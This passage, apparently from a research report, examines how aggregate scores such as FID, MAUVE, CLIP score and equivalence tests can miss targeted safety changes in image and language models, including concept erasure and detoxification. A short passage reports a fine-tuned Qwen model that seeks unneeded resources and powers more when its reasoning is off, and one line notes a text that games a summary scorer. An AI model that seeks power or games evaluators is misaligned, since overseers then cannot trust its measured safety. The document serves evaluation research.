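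Even with a strict margin and a large sample, an equivalence test on a total score can miss a large change on one type of prompt. Suppose the company had set a margin of two points for its total. The 90% interval for the change runs from −1.1 to +0.3 points, so the old and new assistants pass as equivalent, although one gives five times as many unsafe answers to drug requests as the other. The test supports the claim that the overall unsafe rate on this mix of prompts changed by less than two points, which is useful if the mix resembles what users ask, but it doesn't support any claim about drug requests.

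To rule out a five-point change on drug requests, the company could in theory shrink the margin for the total to 0.05 points. With unsafe rates near 10% and independent answers, that would take about 6 million prompts. Testing drug requests directly would take about 620 prompts.

A test also has to be run under the conditions the claim covers. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two copies declined unneeded resources and powers at rates that were equivalent within 3 points, not counting the variation between servers. With reasoning off, the copy trained on mostly harmful advice scored 30 points lower.

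## Experiments that plant a known change and watch the score

Experimenters can test whether a score detects a change by making the change themselves. They take a set of outputs, alter some or all of them in a known way, and calculate the score before and after. They then increase the change, either by altering more of the outputs or by altering each one more severely. If the score stays flat, they can conclude that it is insensitive to the change, because they know the outputs changed.

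Testing several doses of a planted change reveals more than testing one, because a score that responds only to large doses can still register a drastic intervention. A score that improves as the outputs get worse is a more serious problem, because it can lead evaluators to mistake damage for progress.

The planted changes are often cruder than anything a real model would do, such as inserting random words into a paragraph. These experiments can therefore prove that a score misses a certain kind of change, but they can't show how often real interventions produce changes that it misses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that their artificial errors cover the errors of real systems poorly.

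### Removing a whole kind of output

Removing one kind of output is the planted change that most resembles a safety intervention. A distinct cluster of similar outputs is called a mode, and a model that stops producing one has "dropped" that mode. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected tests of this sort from earlier papers, added some of their own, and applied them to twelve scores. Six are fidelity scores, which measure how realistic the generated items are, and six are diversity scores, which measure how much of the variety in the reference set the model reproduces. The twelve do not include FID, MMD or MAUVE.

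In the mode-dropping test, the reference set is a mixture of ten bell-shaped clusters, spaced evenly along a line, in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions. The generated set starts with the same distribution, and each set has 1,000 points. In one version, the experimenters delete up to nine clusters from the generated set, one at a time. In the other, they shrink nine clusters simultaneously until only the tenth is left. In both versions, diversity scores should fall while fidelity scores stay level, because the generated points are still as realistic as before.

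In a further test, the generated set starts with one of the five reference clusters and gains more until it has all five, plus another five that the reference set lacks. Diversity scores should rise and then stay high. The table shows which ones did.

| Diversity score | Clusters deleted one at a time | Nine clusters shrinking together | Clusters added, then invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | pass | fail | pass |
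| Coverage | pass | pass | fail |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail | fail |
| Recall cover | fail | pass | fail |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass | pass |

Only probabilistic recall passed all three, but it failed a stricter requirement that a diversity score be close to 1 when the two sets have the same distribution.

The definitions suggest why improved recall failed when the clusters shrank together. Improved recall measures the share of reference points that lie inside at least one sphere, where each sphere is centred on a generated point and reaches that point's third-nearest generated neighbour. When a cluster has thinned out to a few generated points, those neighbours are far apart, so the spheres are large and can still take in most of the reference cluster. Coverage counts how many spheres around reference points contain a generated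 point, and those spheres don't grow when the model's outputs become rare.

This matters for safety work because many interventions make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. A diversity score such as improved recall might change when a model loses a behaviour completely but not when the behaviour becomes 90% less frequent.

Passing this test does not require much sensitivity. The ten clusters, each a tenth of the data, disappear one at a time, and a score passes if it has dropped by 0.1 at the halfway point, when four or five clusters are gone, and by 0.2 at the end. A behaviour with a prevalence of 1% is a tenth the size of a cluster, so a score could pass comfortably and still fail to detect its removal.

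The fidelity scores had the opposite problem. They should have stayed level, but only three of the six did when clusters disappeared one at a time, and only two did when the clusters shrank together. Someone who used a score that changed as a preservation score could mistake successfully removing a behaviour for damaging the model's remaining outputs.

All twelve scores failed a test in which the two sets were completely separate in one dimension and identical in many others. Räisä and colleagues suspect the cause is straight-line distance, which combines the differences in every dimension, so that a large difference in one is obscured by the rest. Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing, perhaps because they use features from a neural network trained on the reference data. The failure is a form of dilution across features rather than prompts. Testing only the prompts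 that can elicit the behaviour would not fix it, because every output in the experiment already differed in that one dimension.

Some of the scores were also too sensitive. Adding a single outlier to one of the sets made improved precision, improved recall and symmetric precision fail a test they otherwise passed. Improved recall could therefore respond to one outlier but not to the near-disappearance of nine clusters.

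Räisä and colleagues argue that tests on toy distributions are relevant to real data because a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is a reasonable presumption, though a toy test can be harder than real data in the one respect it isolates. They accept that some of their checks are irrelevant to some uses, and that a score can be useful without passing all of them. Their main advice is to use these scores only to compare models with each other, and to check first how much data set size affects the result.

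### Images that get worse while FID gets better

In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues deliberately distorted images and found that stronger distortion could improve the FID score. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, summarises their other findings that FID can contradict human raters and can fail to reflect gradual improvements in quality.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD, which behaved consistently in their tests. It changes both the features, which come from CLIP, a network trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and the distance, which is MMD. An earlier alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance, had changed only the distance. *M3-Score* points out that it still depends on the Inception network, so it misses whatever that network misses. *M3-Score* also cautions that CLIP learned from ordinary photographs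 and may be poorly suited to evaluating X-rays.

Lee and Kim investigated a milder case of the same problem, in which extra sampling steps improve individual images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worsen its FID against COCO. They raised the number of steps from 15 to 50. Raising the guidance scale, which makes images follow the prompt more closely, has the same two effects.

To explain this, they used a geometric reading of the Fréchet distance. Imagine moving every point of the reference cloud to a place in the generated cloud, with as little total movement as possible. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of these moves. Each move has a component along any given direction $w$, so the contribution of that direction is

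$$FD(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is a point in the reference cloud and $T(x)$ is the place it moves to. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the contributions add up to the whole distance.

With 50 steps, the FID was 14.6. The direction for simple or cluttered scenes accounted for 24.0% of the score, followed by a direction that mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting (3.8%) and one mostly about food (2.5%). Together, these three directions out of 2,048 accounted for 30.3%. The labels are approximate. When Lee and Kim built a direction for simplicity directly from examples of simple and cluttered pictures, it accounted for only 10.9% of the FID.

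Two-thirds of the rise in FID came from the largest direction. With more steps, the generator's pictures drifted towards single, simple subjects and away from the busy scenes in COCO. The drift was similar whatever the reference set. FID also got worse against Flickr30K and ImageNet, two other varied collections, but it improved against two collections of faces.

FID hardly changed against MJHQ30K, a set of images chosen for their looks. The generated images drifted away from the reference set along the largest direction, but small improvements along many other directions offset this. This is the kind of cancellation described in the previous section, occurring in a real generator. Anyone using only MJHQ30K might have concluded that the number of steps made no difference.

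The decomposition suggests why FID is a poor measure of whether most targeted behaviour changes worked. Much of the score reflects how cluttered the pictures are, so a slight side effect on composition across all outputs could easily affect it more than removing one celebrity from the outputs would.

### Flicker in videos and missing sheets in proteins

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in video. In 2024 Ge and colleagues tested whether FVD is sensitive to motion as well as appearance. They distorted real clips in two ways. In the first set, every frame of a clip had the same distortion. In the second, the distortion varied from frame to frame, which made the clip flicker. The distortion of individual frames was equally severe in both sets, so any difference between the scores must come from the flicker.

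Lee and Kim rebuilt the test with 2,048 clips of 16 frames each. With mild motion blur, the flickering clips had an FVD 1.41 times that of the steady ones, but with the most severe blur the ratio was only 1.07. When they kept the FVD formula but replaced the I3D features with those from VideoMAE-v2, the video network that Ge and colleagues had recommended, the ratio rose to 3.56 with mild blur and 2.77 with the most severe. The weak response to flicker therefore came largely from the I3D features.

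The fall from 1.41 to 1.07 happened because the blur alone raised the FVD so much that the flicker added little in proportion. The flicker itself did not become less visible as the blur grew worse. One serious fault in a model can therefore mask changes in another, and FVD may be least informative about a targeted behaviour when the model's videos are poor in other ways.

Lee and Kim also checked whether these findings hold for a real video generator, ModelScope. They identified the ten directions most closely associated with flicker and the ten most closely associated with blurred appearance. With I3D features, the flicker directions accounted for about half as much of ModelScope's distance from real video as the appearance directions did, but with VideoMAE-v2 features the two shares were equal. Changing the features therefore had the same kind of effect on a real model as on the planted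 distortions. With a second type of distortion, however, the appearance directions still accounted for more of the distance.

But even together, these directions accounted for only 18% to 38% of the distance between ModelScope's clips and real ones, so the planted distortions missed most of what separated the generator from real video. This is direct evidence that a planted change may bear little resemblance to a model's actual faults.

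Programs that design new proteins are often tested for "designability", which means that some sequence of amino acids would fold into the proposed shape. A program can do well on this test by proposing mostly alpha helices, which are coils that fold easily, and neglecting beta sheets, which are harder to form. Faltings and colleagues introduced Protein FID in 2025 to detect this. They validated the score by planting disturbances in protein structures, and it rose steadily as the disturbances grew.

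Lee and Kim examined 467 structures from a generator called La-Proteina, which clearly showed the fault that Protein FID was meant to detect. The structures were 71% helix and 5% strand, the component of beta sheets, and 58% of them had no sheet at all. Yet the direction that separates helices from sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. Another direction, which reflects how regular and idealised a structure is, accounted for 66%.

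Protein FID responded to these structures, but mainly for a reason other than the one people had in mind. If a new version of the generator restored the beta sheets but its structures stayed just as regular, the score might barely improve. A score that responds steadily to planted changes may still fail to track the fault people adopted it to detect.

### Errors that MAUVE misses

MAUVE can lose information about a change either when a language model turns the text into features or when the algorithm clusters those features. The main experiments on MAUVE date from 2022 and used small models that are now old, so their exact numbers are outdated. The experiments are still useful because they show which stage loses the information.

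He et al. tested the features used to calculate MAUVE. They took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each and used half as the reference set and half in place of a model's output. Since people wrote both halves, MAUVE was close to 1. They then replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones at the start, middle or end of every paragraph that stood in for model output, and calculated MAUVE with features from GPT-2, the default, and from another language model, RoBERTa.

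| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 features | MAUVE with RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2 features, gibberish at the start of every paragraph lowered the MAUVE score by about 1%, while the same amount at the end made it collapse. MAUVE takes its features from the model's representation of the last token. He et al. found that GPT-2 mostly attends to the text just before the current token, whereas RoBERTa also attends strongly to specific distant tokens. These attention patterns are consistent with the results but don't prove what caused them.

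Dilution across outputs can't explain this blind spot, because the experimenters damaged every paragraph. Neither a larger sample nor testing only a subset of the outputs would have helped. Suppose a company trained its assistant to open certain answers with a warning and otherwise reply as before. Even if the company tested only the prompts that call for a warning, the change would come at the start of each answer, where this version of MAUVE is least sensitive.

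MAUVE can also miss changes at the end of a text because of how later studies have calculated it. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) report in *ACTG-ARL* that studies of synthetic text designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data have often used models that process only the first 128 or 256 tokens. No experiment is needed to show that changes after that point can't affect the score. In one of the paper's two data sets, a collection of clinical notes, the average note has about 450 tokens, so a 128-token window covers little more than a quarter of it.

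Hu and colleagues also warn that weak feature models can inflate MAUVE and conceal real differences in quality. They switched to models trained on scientific or medical text, with a window of 512 tokens. They also had a language model label each text for attributes such as medical specialty and patient outcome, then compared how often each label occurred in the real and synthetic notes. A change in one attribute is much easier to find this way than in a single score for the whole text.

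The clusters lose information too. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, make this precise for the KL divergence, on which MAUVE is based. If $p$ is the distribution of human text, $q$ that of the model's text, and $c$ the cluster to which a text belongs, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\text{text} \mid c)\,\|\,q(\text{text} \mid c)\big)$$

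The first term on the right compares how often texts fall into each cluster. The second compares the texts within each cluster, and a score based on cluster counts omits it. Because the second term is never negative, the true cluster divergence is never larger than the full difference.

To find out what the missing term contains, Pimentel and colleagues altered 2,500 human-written articles and compared them with another 2,500 unaltered ones. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores. On every cluster-based score, the human text without these words was still closer to human writing than ordinary text from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Cutting each article to a third of its length had a larger effect. Removing all common function words, or shuffling the words, produced very large distances.

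They also examined what the clusters represent. When the clusters came from general web text, a text's cluster helped to predict whether a review was favourable, but was little help in predicting a text's topic or author. The clusters captured topic and author only when the experimenters derived them from collections in which these were the main differences. In normal use, the clusters come from the two sets of text being compared. A topic that takes up 1% of the text is unlikely to shape them much, so MAUVE could easily miss an intervention that made a model stop discussing that topic.

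The choice of features also determines which small errors affect the score. Missing articles hardly changed the scores that Pimentel and colleagues calculated with GPT-2 features, but He and colleagues found that they lowered MAUVE drastically with features from ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that don't belong. Sentences in the wrong order could also be detected with ELECTRA features, but not reliably with GPT-2 or RoBERTa features. Readers therefore can't tell which kinds of change a MAUVE value could reflect unless the report names the feature model.

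Several other text scores did badly in the same study. Generative perplexity, for which lower is supposed to be better, was 4.5 for random strings made from the ten most common four-word sequences and 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs. BERTScore compares a summary with reference summaries. Its combined score did not decline when the experimenters cut off the ends of summaries, because precision rose as recall fell. UniEval, which scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it, gave 0.905 to a text that merely described itself as a coherent and relevant summary, while genuine summaries averaged 0.864.

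### Insensitivity by design

Designers of distributional scores partly intend them to respond slowly to small changes. When Ackerman and colleagues moved a tenth of the points away in a simulation, scores that depend on each point's few nearest neighbours rose early, while FID started more slowly. They treat this slower start as a sign of a properly "distributional" score, which reflects the overall shape of the data rather than local detail.

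A score that responds little to small changes is sensible for comparing two general-purpose generators, because one that jumped whenever a small group of outputs changed would rank models by their quirks. That slow start is a defect when testing whether an intervention changed one small group of outputs.

There is also evidence that discarding information can make a score better at ranking models. Pimentel and colleagues compared several divergences with human ratings of text from eight systems. Every divergence agreed better with the ratings when calculated from clusters than from the text itself. They suggest that modern generators already write grammatical text, so a score that ignores surface details can better reflect coherence, where the systems still differ. They add that the same insensitivity makes such scores easier to game. The comparison is narrow because all eight systems were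 versions of GPT-2, but it shows that a score that passes more planted-change tests does not necessarily rank models better.

He et al. note that BLEU, an old score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, passed all of their translation tests, yet newer scores that failed some of them agree better with human judges. They recommend continuing to use the newer scores while keeping the blind spots in mind, and combining scores that have different weaknesses.

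Better features remove some blind spots, as VideoMAE-v2 did for flicker and RoBERTa did for errors at the start of a text. But no set of features is sensitive to everything that might matter, and features that improve the score in one respect can make it too sensitive in another. ELECTRA features did best of the three in He and colleagues' tests, but they penalised missing articles and prepositions so heavily that the authors think the score needs recalibrating.

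A developer can test with little effort whether a score would register a particular intervention by planting the intended change, rather than relying on the score's general reputation. The company with the drug-advice problem could take 10,000 answers from its old assistant, replace the 100 answers to drug requests with the refusals it wants, and recalculate its score before retraining. If the score stayed within its usual noise, a flat result after the real retraining would be no evidence that the retraining had failed.

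## Trials of concept erasure in image generators

Trials of concept erasure involve real attempts to make a model safer, unlike trials with planted changes. Researchers who propose an erasure method normally test whether the edited model still produces the erased concept and how well it generates everything else. Readers can then check whether the general scores changed when the targeted behaviour did.

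### The usual protocol

To measure how well erasure works, researchers generate images before and after it from prompts that tend to produce the concept, then run a detector on both sets. NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, identifies exposed body parts, and the Q16 classifier flags violence and other unsafe content. If the detector finds $N$ instances in the original model's images and $\hat N$ in the edited model's, the erasure rate is $1-\hat N/N$.

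To measure preservation, researchers generate images from ordinary captions, usually from COCO, and calculate FID and the CLIP score. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP contains one network for images and one for text, which give similar lists of numbers to an image and its own caption. If $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$ are the lists for an image $I$ and a text $T$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

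$$\mathrm{CS}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Many papers multiply the CLIP score by 100, and on that scale Stable Diffusion's images usually score between 26 and 32 against their own captions. Researchers also use the score to measure efficacy, where lower is better, because after Snoopy is erased, an image generated from a prompt for Snoopy should match the name poorly.

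Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, surveyed the tests used for 20 earlier erasure methods. Eight of the papers used FID on COCO to check the effect on other concepts, and six used the CLIP score on COCO.

In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how little one can learn about the target from these general scores. Their Embedding Sanitizer is a small network that cleans up the numerical form of a prompt before Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses it. They compared it with eight other methods on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The table gives the erasure rates for sexual content next to the general scores.

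| Method | Sexual content removed | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.31 | 25.15 |
| Embedding Sanitizer | 90.2% | 31.00 | 24.56 |
| ESD | 72.7% | 29.25 | 24.38 |
| Moderator | 50.3% | 31.57 | 25.38 |
| Negative prompt | 49.0% | 30.24 | 30.63 |
| SLD | 45.3% | 30.60 | 29.67 |
| SafeGen | 43.8% | 31.26 | 25.58 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.2% | 30.84 | 26.49 |
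| POSI | 22.6% | 30.08 | 25.71 |
| Rickrolling | 4.0% | 31.21 | 25.54 |

The sanitizer reduced the number of detections from 674 to 66, while Rickrolling reduced it only to 647. On average across the seven kinds of inappropriate content in I2P, the sanitizer removed 74.77% and Rickrolling 0.06%. Yet the two differ by only 0.21 in CLIP score and 0.98 in FID, and both are close to the original model, so you can't tell from these two scores alone which method worked.

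Two experimental versions of the sanitizer had even closer scores, with the same CLIP score and FIDs that differed by 0.02. But on one set of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, one version removed 99% of the unsafe content and the other 64%.

Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, found a similar pattern when they varied their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They inserted small correcting networks into different parts of the generator and measured FID against the unedited model's images. The share of images with nudity was 62.7% in the original model and fell to 41.8%, 24.7%, 16.8% or zero depending on the placement, with FIDs of 18.74, 19.34, 19.39 and 19.27 respectively. On the newer FLUX.1-schnell, three methods with FIDs between 14.5 and 14.9 had unsafe rates of 12.6%, 18.3% and 19.6%.

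The efficacy tests also have weaknesses. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Six-CD* that most I2P prompts rarely produce the unwanted content even in the original model. If a prompt produces nudity in one attempt out of five, four-fifths of its images are uninformative and lower a plain unsafe rate. The erasure rate largely avoids this problem, because a prompt that never produces nudity adds nothing to either $N$ or $\hat N$. That may explain why results for nine methods hardly changed when Ren and colleagues kept only the most effective prompts. Those results correlated with results from the full set at 0.977 for harmful content and 0.984 for nudity.

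The detectors also make mistakes. *SPQR* replaces Q16 with a newer classifier, LLaVA-Guard, because of evidence that Q16 is unreliable. Three people labelled 250 images to check LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet together. On average across five kinds of content, the detectors flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. With those error rates, a fall in unsafe images would look about a fifth smaller than it is.

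### Eleven methods and eighteen concepts

Fuchi and Takagi designed a benchmark, EraseEval, to test both sides of erasure more thoroughly. They applied 11 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one concept at a time. The 18 concepts were six objects and four each of artistic styles, copyrighted characters or logos, and celebrities. Each of the 198 edited models received four scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

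- $M_1$ uses a prompt that names the concept. The original and edited models both generate images from it, GPT-4o describes them, and the score is the similarity of the descriptions. An image that still shows the concept scores 0.
- $M_2$ uses a prompt that implies the concept without naming it, such as a description of a famous painting instead of the painter's name. It compares the images directly, and an image that shows the concept again scores 0.
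- $M_3$ is the edited model's CLIP score on COCO captions, as a fraction of the original's.
- $M_4$ depends on CMMD, the replacement for FID that combines CLIP features with MMD. It is 1 if the CMMD on COCO captions has not risen and 0 if it has at least doubled.

With CS for the CLIP score, the two preservation scores simplify to

$$M_3=\min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{CS}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{CS}_{\text{old}}},\,1\right),\qquad M_4=\max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(2-\frac{\mathrm{CMMD}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{CMMD}_{\text{old}}},\,1\right)\right)$$

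and the overall score is the geometric mean, $M=\sqrt[4]{M_1M_2M_3M_4}$, which a low value on any one score pulls down sharply.

The next table gives the range of average scores for ten of the eleven methods. It leaves out SDD, which badly damaged the generator.

| Erased concepts | $M_1$: concept named | $M_2$: concept implied | $M_3$: CLIP score | $M_4$: CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.485–0.957 | 0.279–0.659 | 0.964–1.000 | 0.811–0.999 |
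| Artistic styles | 0.928–0.977 | 0.178–0.415 | 0.981–1.000 | 0.818–1.000 |
| Characters and logos | 0.951–0.970 | 0.425–0.688 | 0.973–1.000 | 0.803–1.000 |
| Celebrities | 0.963–0.969 | 0.524–0.749 | 0.975–1.000 | 0.808–1.000 |

Nearly all the preservation scores are close to 1. The low end of the $M_4$ column comes from one method, SPM, and the other nine never average below 0.945. The efficacy scores vary much more, especially when the prompt only implies the concept.

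Dogs were the hardest test. Eight of the 11 methods scored exactly 0 on $M_2$ for them, which means a dog appeared in every test image, yet all eight kept at least 97.8% of the original CLIP score on COCO. For Van Gogh's style, seven methods scored 0 on $M_2$, although every method scored at least 0.94 when the prompt named him. Those seven had stopped his name from producing the style but had not removed the style from the model.

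Averages within the benchmark also hide failures. ESD, one of the earliest erasure methods, scored 0 on $M_1$ for cats, dogs and frogs and about 0.97 for tench (a fish), petrol pumps and golf balls, but its average for objects was 0.485. The last three belong to Imagenette, a small collection of easily recognised objects that earlier studies often used. All 11 methods erased these objects when the prompt named them, so that test can't separate good methods from bad ones.

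The overall score understates ESD's failures because Fuchi and Takagi average each measure over the concepts before combining the four measures. ESD scores 0.617 for objects this way, but would score about 0.43 if they combined the measures for each concept first and then averaged the results.

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are not simple success rates, as SDD shows. Its CLIP score on COCO fell to between 34% and 40% of the original, so its images had little to do with their captions, yet its $M_1$ was still about 0.94. Descriptions of quite different images evidently count as similar, so $M_1$ is little more than a check on whether the concept is present. An $M_2$ of 0.5 may mean that the concept returned in some images, or that it never returned but the images changed a good deal in other ways. The zeros are easier to interpret, but five images per prompt are too few to give a precise failure rate.

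### What a flat FID is evidence of

Fuchi and Takagi used CMMD instead of FID for two reasons. The usual FID test takes 30,000 images, and repeating it for every concept takes a lot of computation. FID's Inception network was also trained on ImageNet, which makes prompts unlike those in COCO hard to evaluate. CMMD gives stable results with fewer images, so they used about 1,000 captions.

These are sound reasons for preferring CMMD, but FID's known blind spots can't be the main cause of the flat preservation scores, since CMMD was flat as well. The scores were flat because very few COCO captions call for Snoopy or a painting by Van Gogh. The prevalence of the targeted behaviour is therefore close to zero, and dilution hides its removal whichever formula is used.

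Fuchi and Takagi go too far in concluding from the near-identical values that CLIP score, FID and CMMD are not proper evaluation criteria. A developer checking that erasing Van Gogh hasn't spoiled pictures of kitchens and buses hopes that scores on captions about those subjects won't change. Ten methods passed that test because they had done little damage of this kind.

The eleventh method, SDD, severely damaged the generator, as shown by the collapse of its CLIP score and CMMD on COCO captions. This test is worth keeping because efficacy scores alone might have made SDD look like the best way to erase a style. Its average $M_2$ for artistic styles was the highest of all, at 0.578, and its $M_1$ was in line with the others.

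General scores also reflect damage that builds up gradually. Gong and colleagues erased 10, 20 and then 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With a method called MACE, FID on COCO worsened from 37.6 to 44.0 and then to 62.3. The share of images in which a classifier recognised the celebrities who were meant to stay fell from 86% to 84% and then to 79%. The damage was therefore clear from the general score, even though the COCO captions were unrelated to celebrities.

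A good preservation score does not show that the target concept was erased, since a model left unedited would score perfectly. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) gives an example from tuning its method, CARE, on the actor Bruce Lee. At the most cautious setting, pictures of Tom Cruise had an FID of 4.1, the best in the series. But the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 30.0, compared with 30.8 in the unedited model, so the method had erased almost nothing. At a stronger setting, the FID rose slightly, to 6.5, while the CLIP score for Bruce Lee fell to 17.2.

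COCO captions also cover few concepts close to the target. Erasing Snoopy could degrade images of other cartoon characters without affecting images of kitchens or buses. More recent tests are designed to detect this kind of damage.

### Measuring closer to the target

Ren and colleagues check whether erasing a concept also damages the rest of a prompt that mentions it. In one example, the prompt describes Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. After SDD erases Iron Man, the image lacks both him and the fireworks. A detector for Iron Man would count this as a success, and a test on COCO captions would not include this prompt.

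The "in-prompt CLIP score" measures how well an edited model preserves the rest of a prompt that contains the unwanted concept. The model generates an image from the full prompt, and the score compares that image with a version of the prompt that leaves the concept out. For the prompt "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger", the image should still match "eating a burger". An unedited model would also score well, because its picture of Mickey Mouse would include the burger. The score therefore measures only preservation, and a detector is needed to check whether the concept was removed.

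Gong and colleagues calculate FID at three levels: COCO captions for general quality ("benign"), related concepts ("near-neighbour"), and the target's broader category ("superclass"), such as dogs for Snoopy. At each level they compare the edited model's images with the unedited model's rather than with photographs, so the score measures how much the erasure changed the output. The near-neighbour test corresponds to asking the retrained chat assistant legitimate questions about medicines.

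The results after erasing Snoopy show what the extra levels add. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, COCO | FID, Winnie | FID, Hello Kitty | FID, Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 20.07 | 19.32 | 25.23 | 21.07 | 19.74 |
| SPM | 19.38 | 19.53 | 26.63 | 21.99 | 32.37 |
| SPEED | 20.90 | 20.45 | 25.97 | 25.71 | 21.43 |
| Co-Erasing | 23.19 | 24.64 | 34.87 | 49.06 | 77.84 |
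| ESD | 25.44 | 25.53 | 37.08 | 33.14 | 26.52 |
| MACE | 23.50 | 27.71 | 58.41 | 86.81 | 91.78 |

The worst FID is 1.4 times the best on COCO captions but 4.6 times the best for Pikachu. Co-Erasing appears to change images slightly less than ESD on COCO, but it changed Pikachu far more. The COCO score correctly ranked MACE last but greatly understated the differences between methods. For the broader category of dogs, FIDs ranged from 24.5 with GRACE to 75.4 with MACE. These comparisons come from GRACE's developers, who had an interest in a test on which their method does well.

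Upman and colleagues report the CLIP score for each erased concept and the FID for each retained one, without averaging over the retained concepts. After they erased Snoopy with MACE, the FIDs were 118 for Mickey Mouse, 112 for SpongeBob, 82 for Pikachu, 66 for a legislator and 43 for a dog. With SPM, they were between 24 and 35 for the cartoon characters and below 20 for the legislator and the dog. Both methods appear to do the most damage to the concepts most similar to the erased one, though FIDs for different subjects aren't strictly comparable, because some subjects vary more than others. Upman and colleagues took the figures for older methods from an earlier paper instead of repeating the tests.

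The results for celebrities show why the choice of score matters even with the right prompts. After MACE erased Bruce Lee, pictures of the actress Anne Hathaway had a CLIP score of 31.91, almost the same as the original 31.96, but an FID of 75. After SPM erased him, the CLIP score was still 31.96 and the FID was 9.5. Judged by CLIP score alone, both methods seem to have left pictures of her almost unchanged.

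The two scores disagree because one compares the images with the words in the prompt, while FID compares them with the images the model used to produce. A picture can still match the words "Anne Hathaway" when its composition and style have changed completely. A high FID is therefore evidence that the images have changed, but not necessarily that they have become worse.

The CLIP score is also an imprecise measure of erasure, because no particular value means the concept is gone. In the Snoopy comparison, the score fell from 28.3 in the original model to 25.4 with ESD and 19.4 with SPM. SPM's lower score suggests that it erased more, but neither score gives the share of images in which a viewer would still recognise Snoopy. A detector can estimate that share, subject to its own errors.

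### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

All these tests evaluate a model as its developer released it. Companies often fine-tune image generators after release, for example to suit a customer's style. *SPQR* examines whether the erasure lasts when the new training images are harmless and nobody is trying to undo it.

The benchmark fine-tunes 11 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measures the change in harmful output, $\Delta_h$, on prompts that tend to produce it. It converts this change into a robustness score:

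$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

By this formula a model whose harmfulness hasn't changed gets 0.5, and a lower score means that it has become more harmful.

After full fine-tuning on COCO, FID improved for all 11 models, by between 0.8 and 217 points, and the CLIP score didn't fall for any of them. But four of the models had a robustness score below 0.5. The two lowest were FMN, at 0.149, and AdvUnlearn, at 0.159, whose FIDs had improved by 64 and 57 points. A company that relied on FID and CLIP score to approve the update would have seen no sign that these models had become less safe.

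The improvement in FID is not surprising, since training on ordinary photographs should make a model's output more like them and can repair damage that the erasure did to image quality. The same training can apparently bring back some of the erased content. The outcome also depends on the data. With captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, six of the 11 models averaged below 0.5, and ESD fell from 0.684 to 0.291.

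The robustness scores are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. By the formula in *SPQR*, seven of the 11 models became less harmful after fine-tuning on COCO, although the paper describes the overall result as a collapse of safety. The scale of $\Delta_h$ is uncertain, but if it is in percentage points, as the benchmark's separate safety score suggests, FMN's 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only about 1.7 points in harmful output. The unsafe rates before and after fine-tuning would be easier to interpret.

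## Trials of steering, unlearning and detoxification in language models

Developers also use steering, unlearning and detoxification to change particular behaviours in language models. Detoxification makes a model less likely to write insults, threats and other abuse. As with concept erasure, researchers who rely on a convenient score can misjudge both how well a method changes the target behaviour and how well it preserves the model's other behaviour.

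### Detoxification and average loss

A simple preservation score for a detoxified model is its loss on ordinary text, the logarithm of its perplexity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that detoxification raised this loss. Detoxification also made the models' coverage of topics and dialects more biased, which could make them work worse for marginalised groups.

An average loss can easily hide disproportionate harm to a minority dialect. Suppose that 2% of the test text is in such a dialect, and that detoxification raises the loss by 0.30 on that text and by 0.05 on everything else. The average loss rises by 0.055, only slightly more than the 0.05 it would rise if the dialect were affected no more than the rest. Perplexity rises by 5.7% overall but by 35% on the dialect text.

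*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) calculates perplexity separately on four sets of tweets. Two sets, one toxic and one harmless, are in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. The third contains harmless tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and the fourth contains African-American English equivalents of the harmless White-Aligned English tweets. Because the equivalents cover the same subjects, an extra rise in perplexity on them would point to the dialect rather than the topic.

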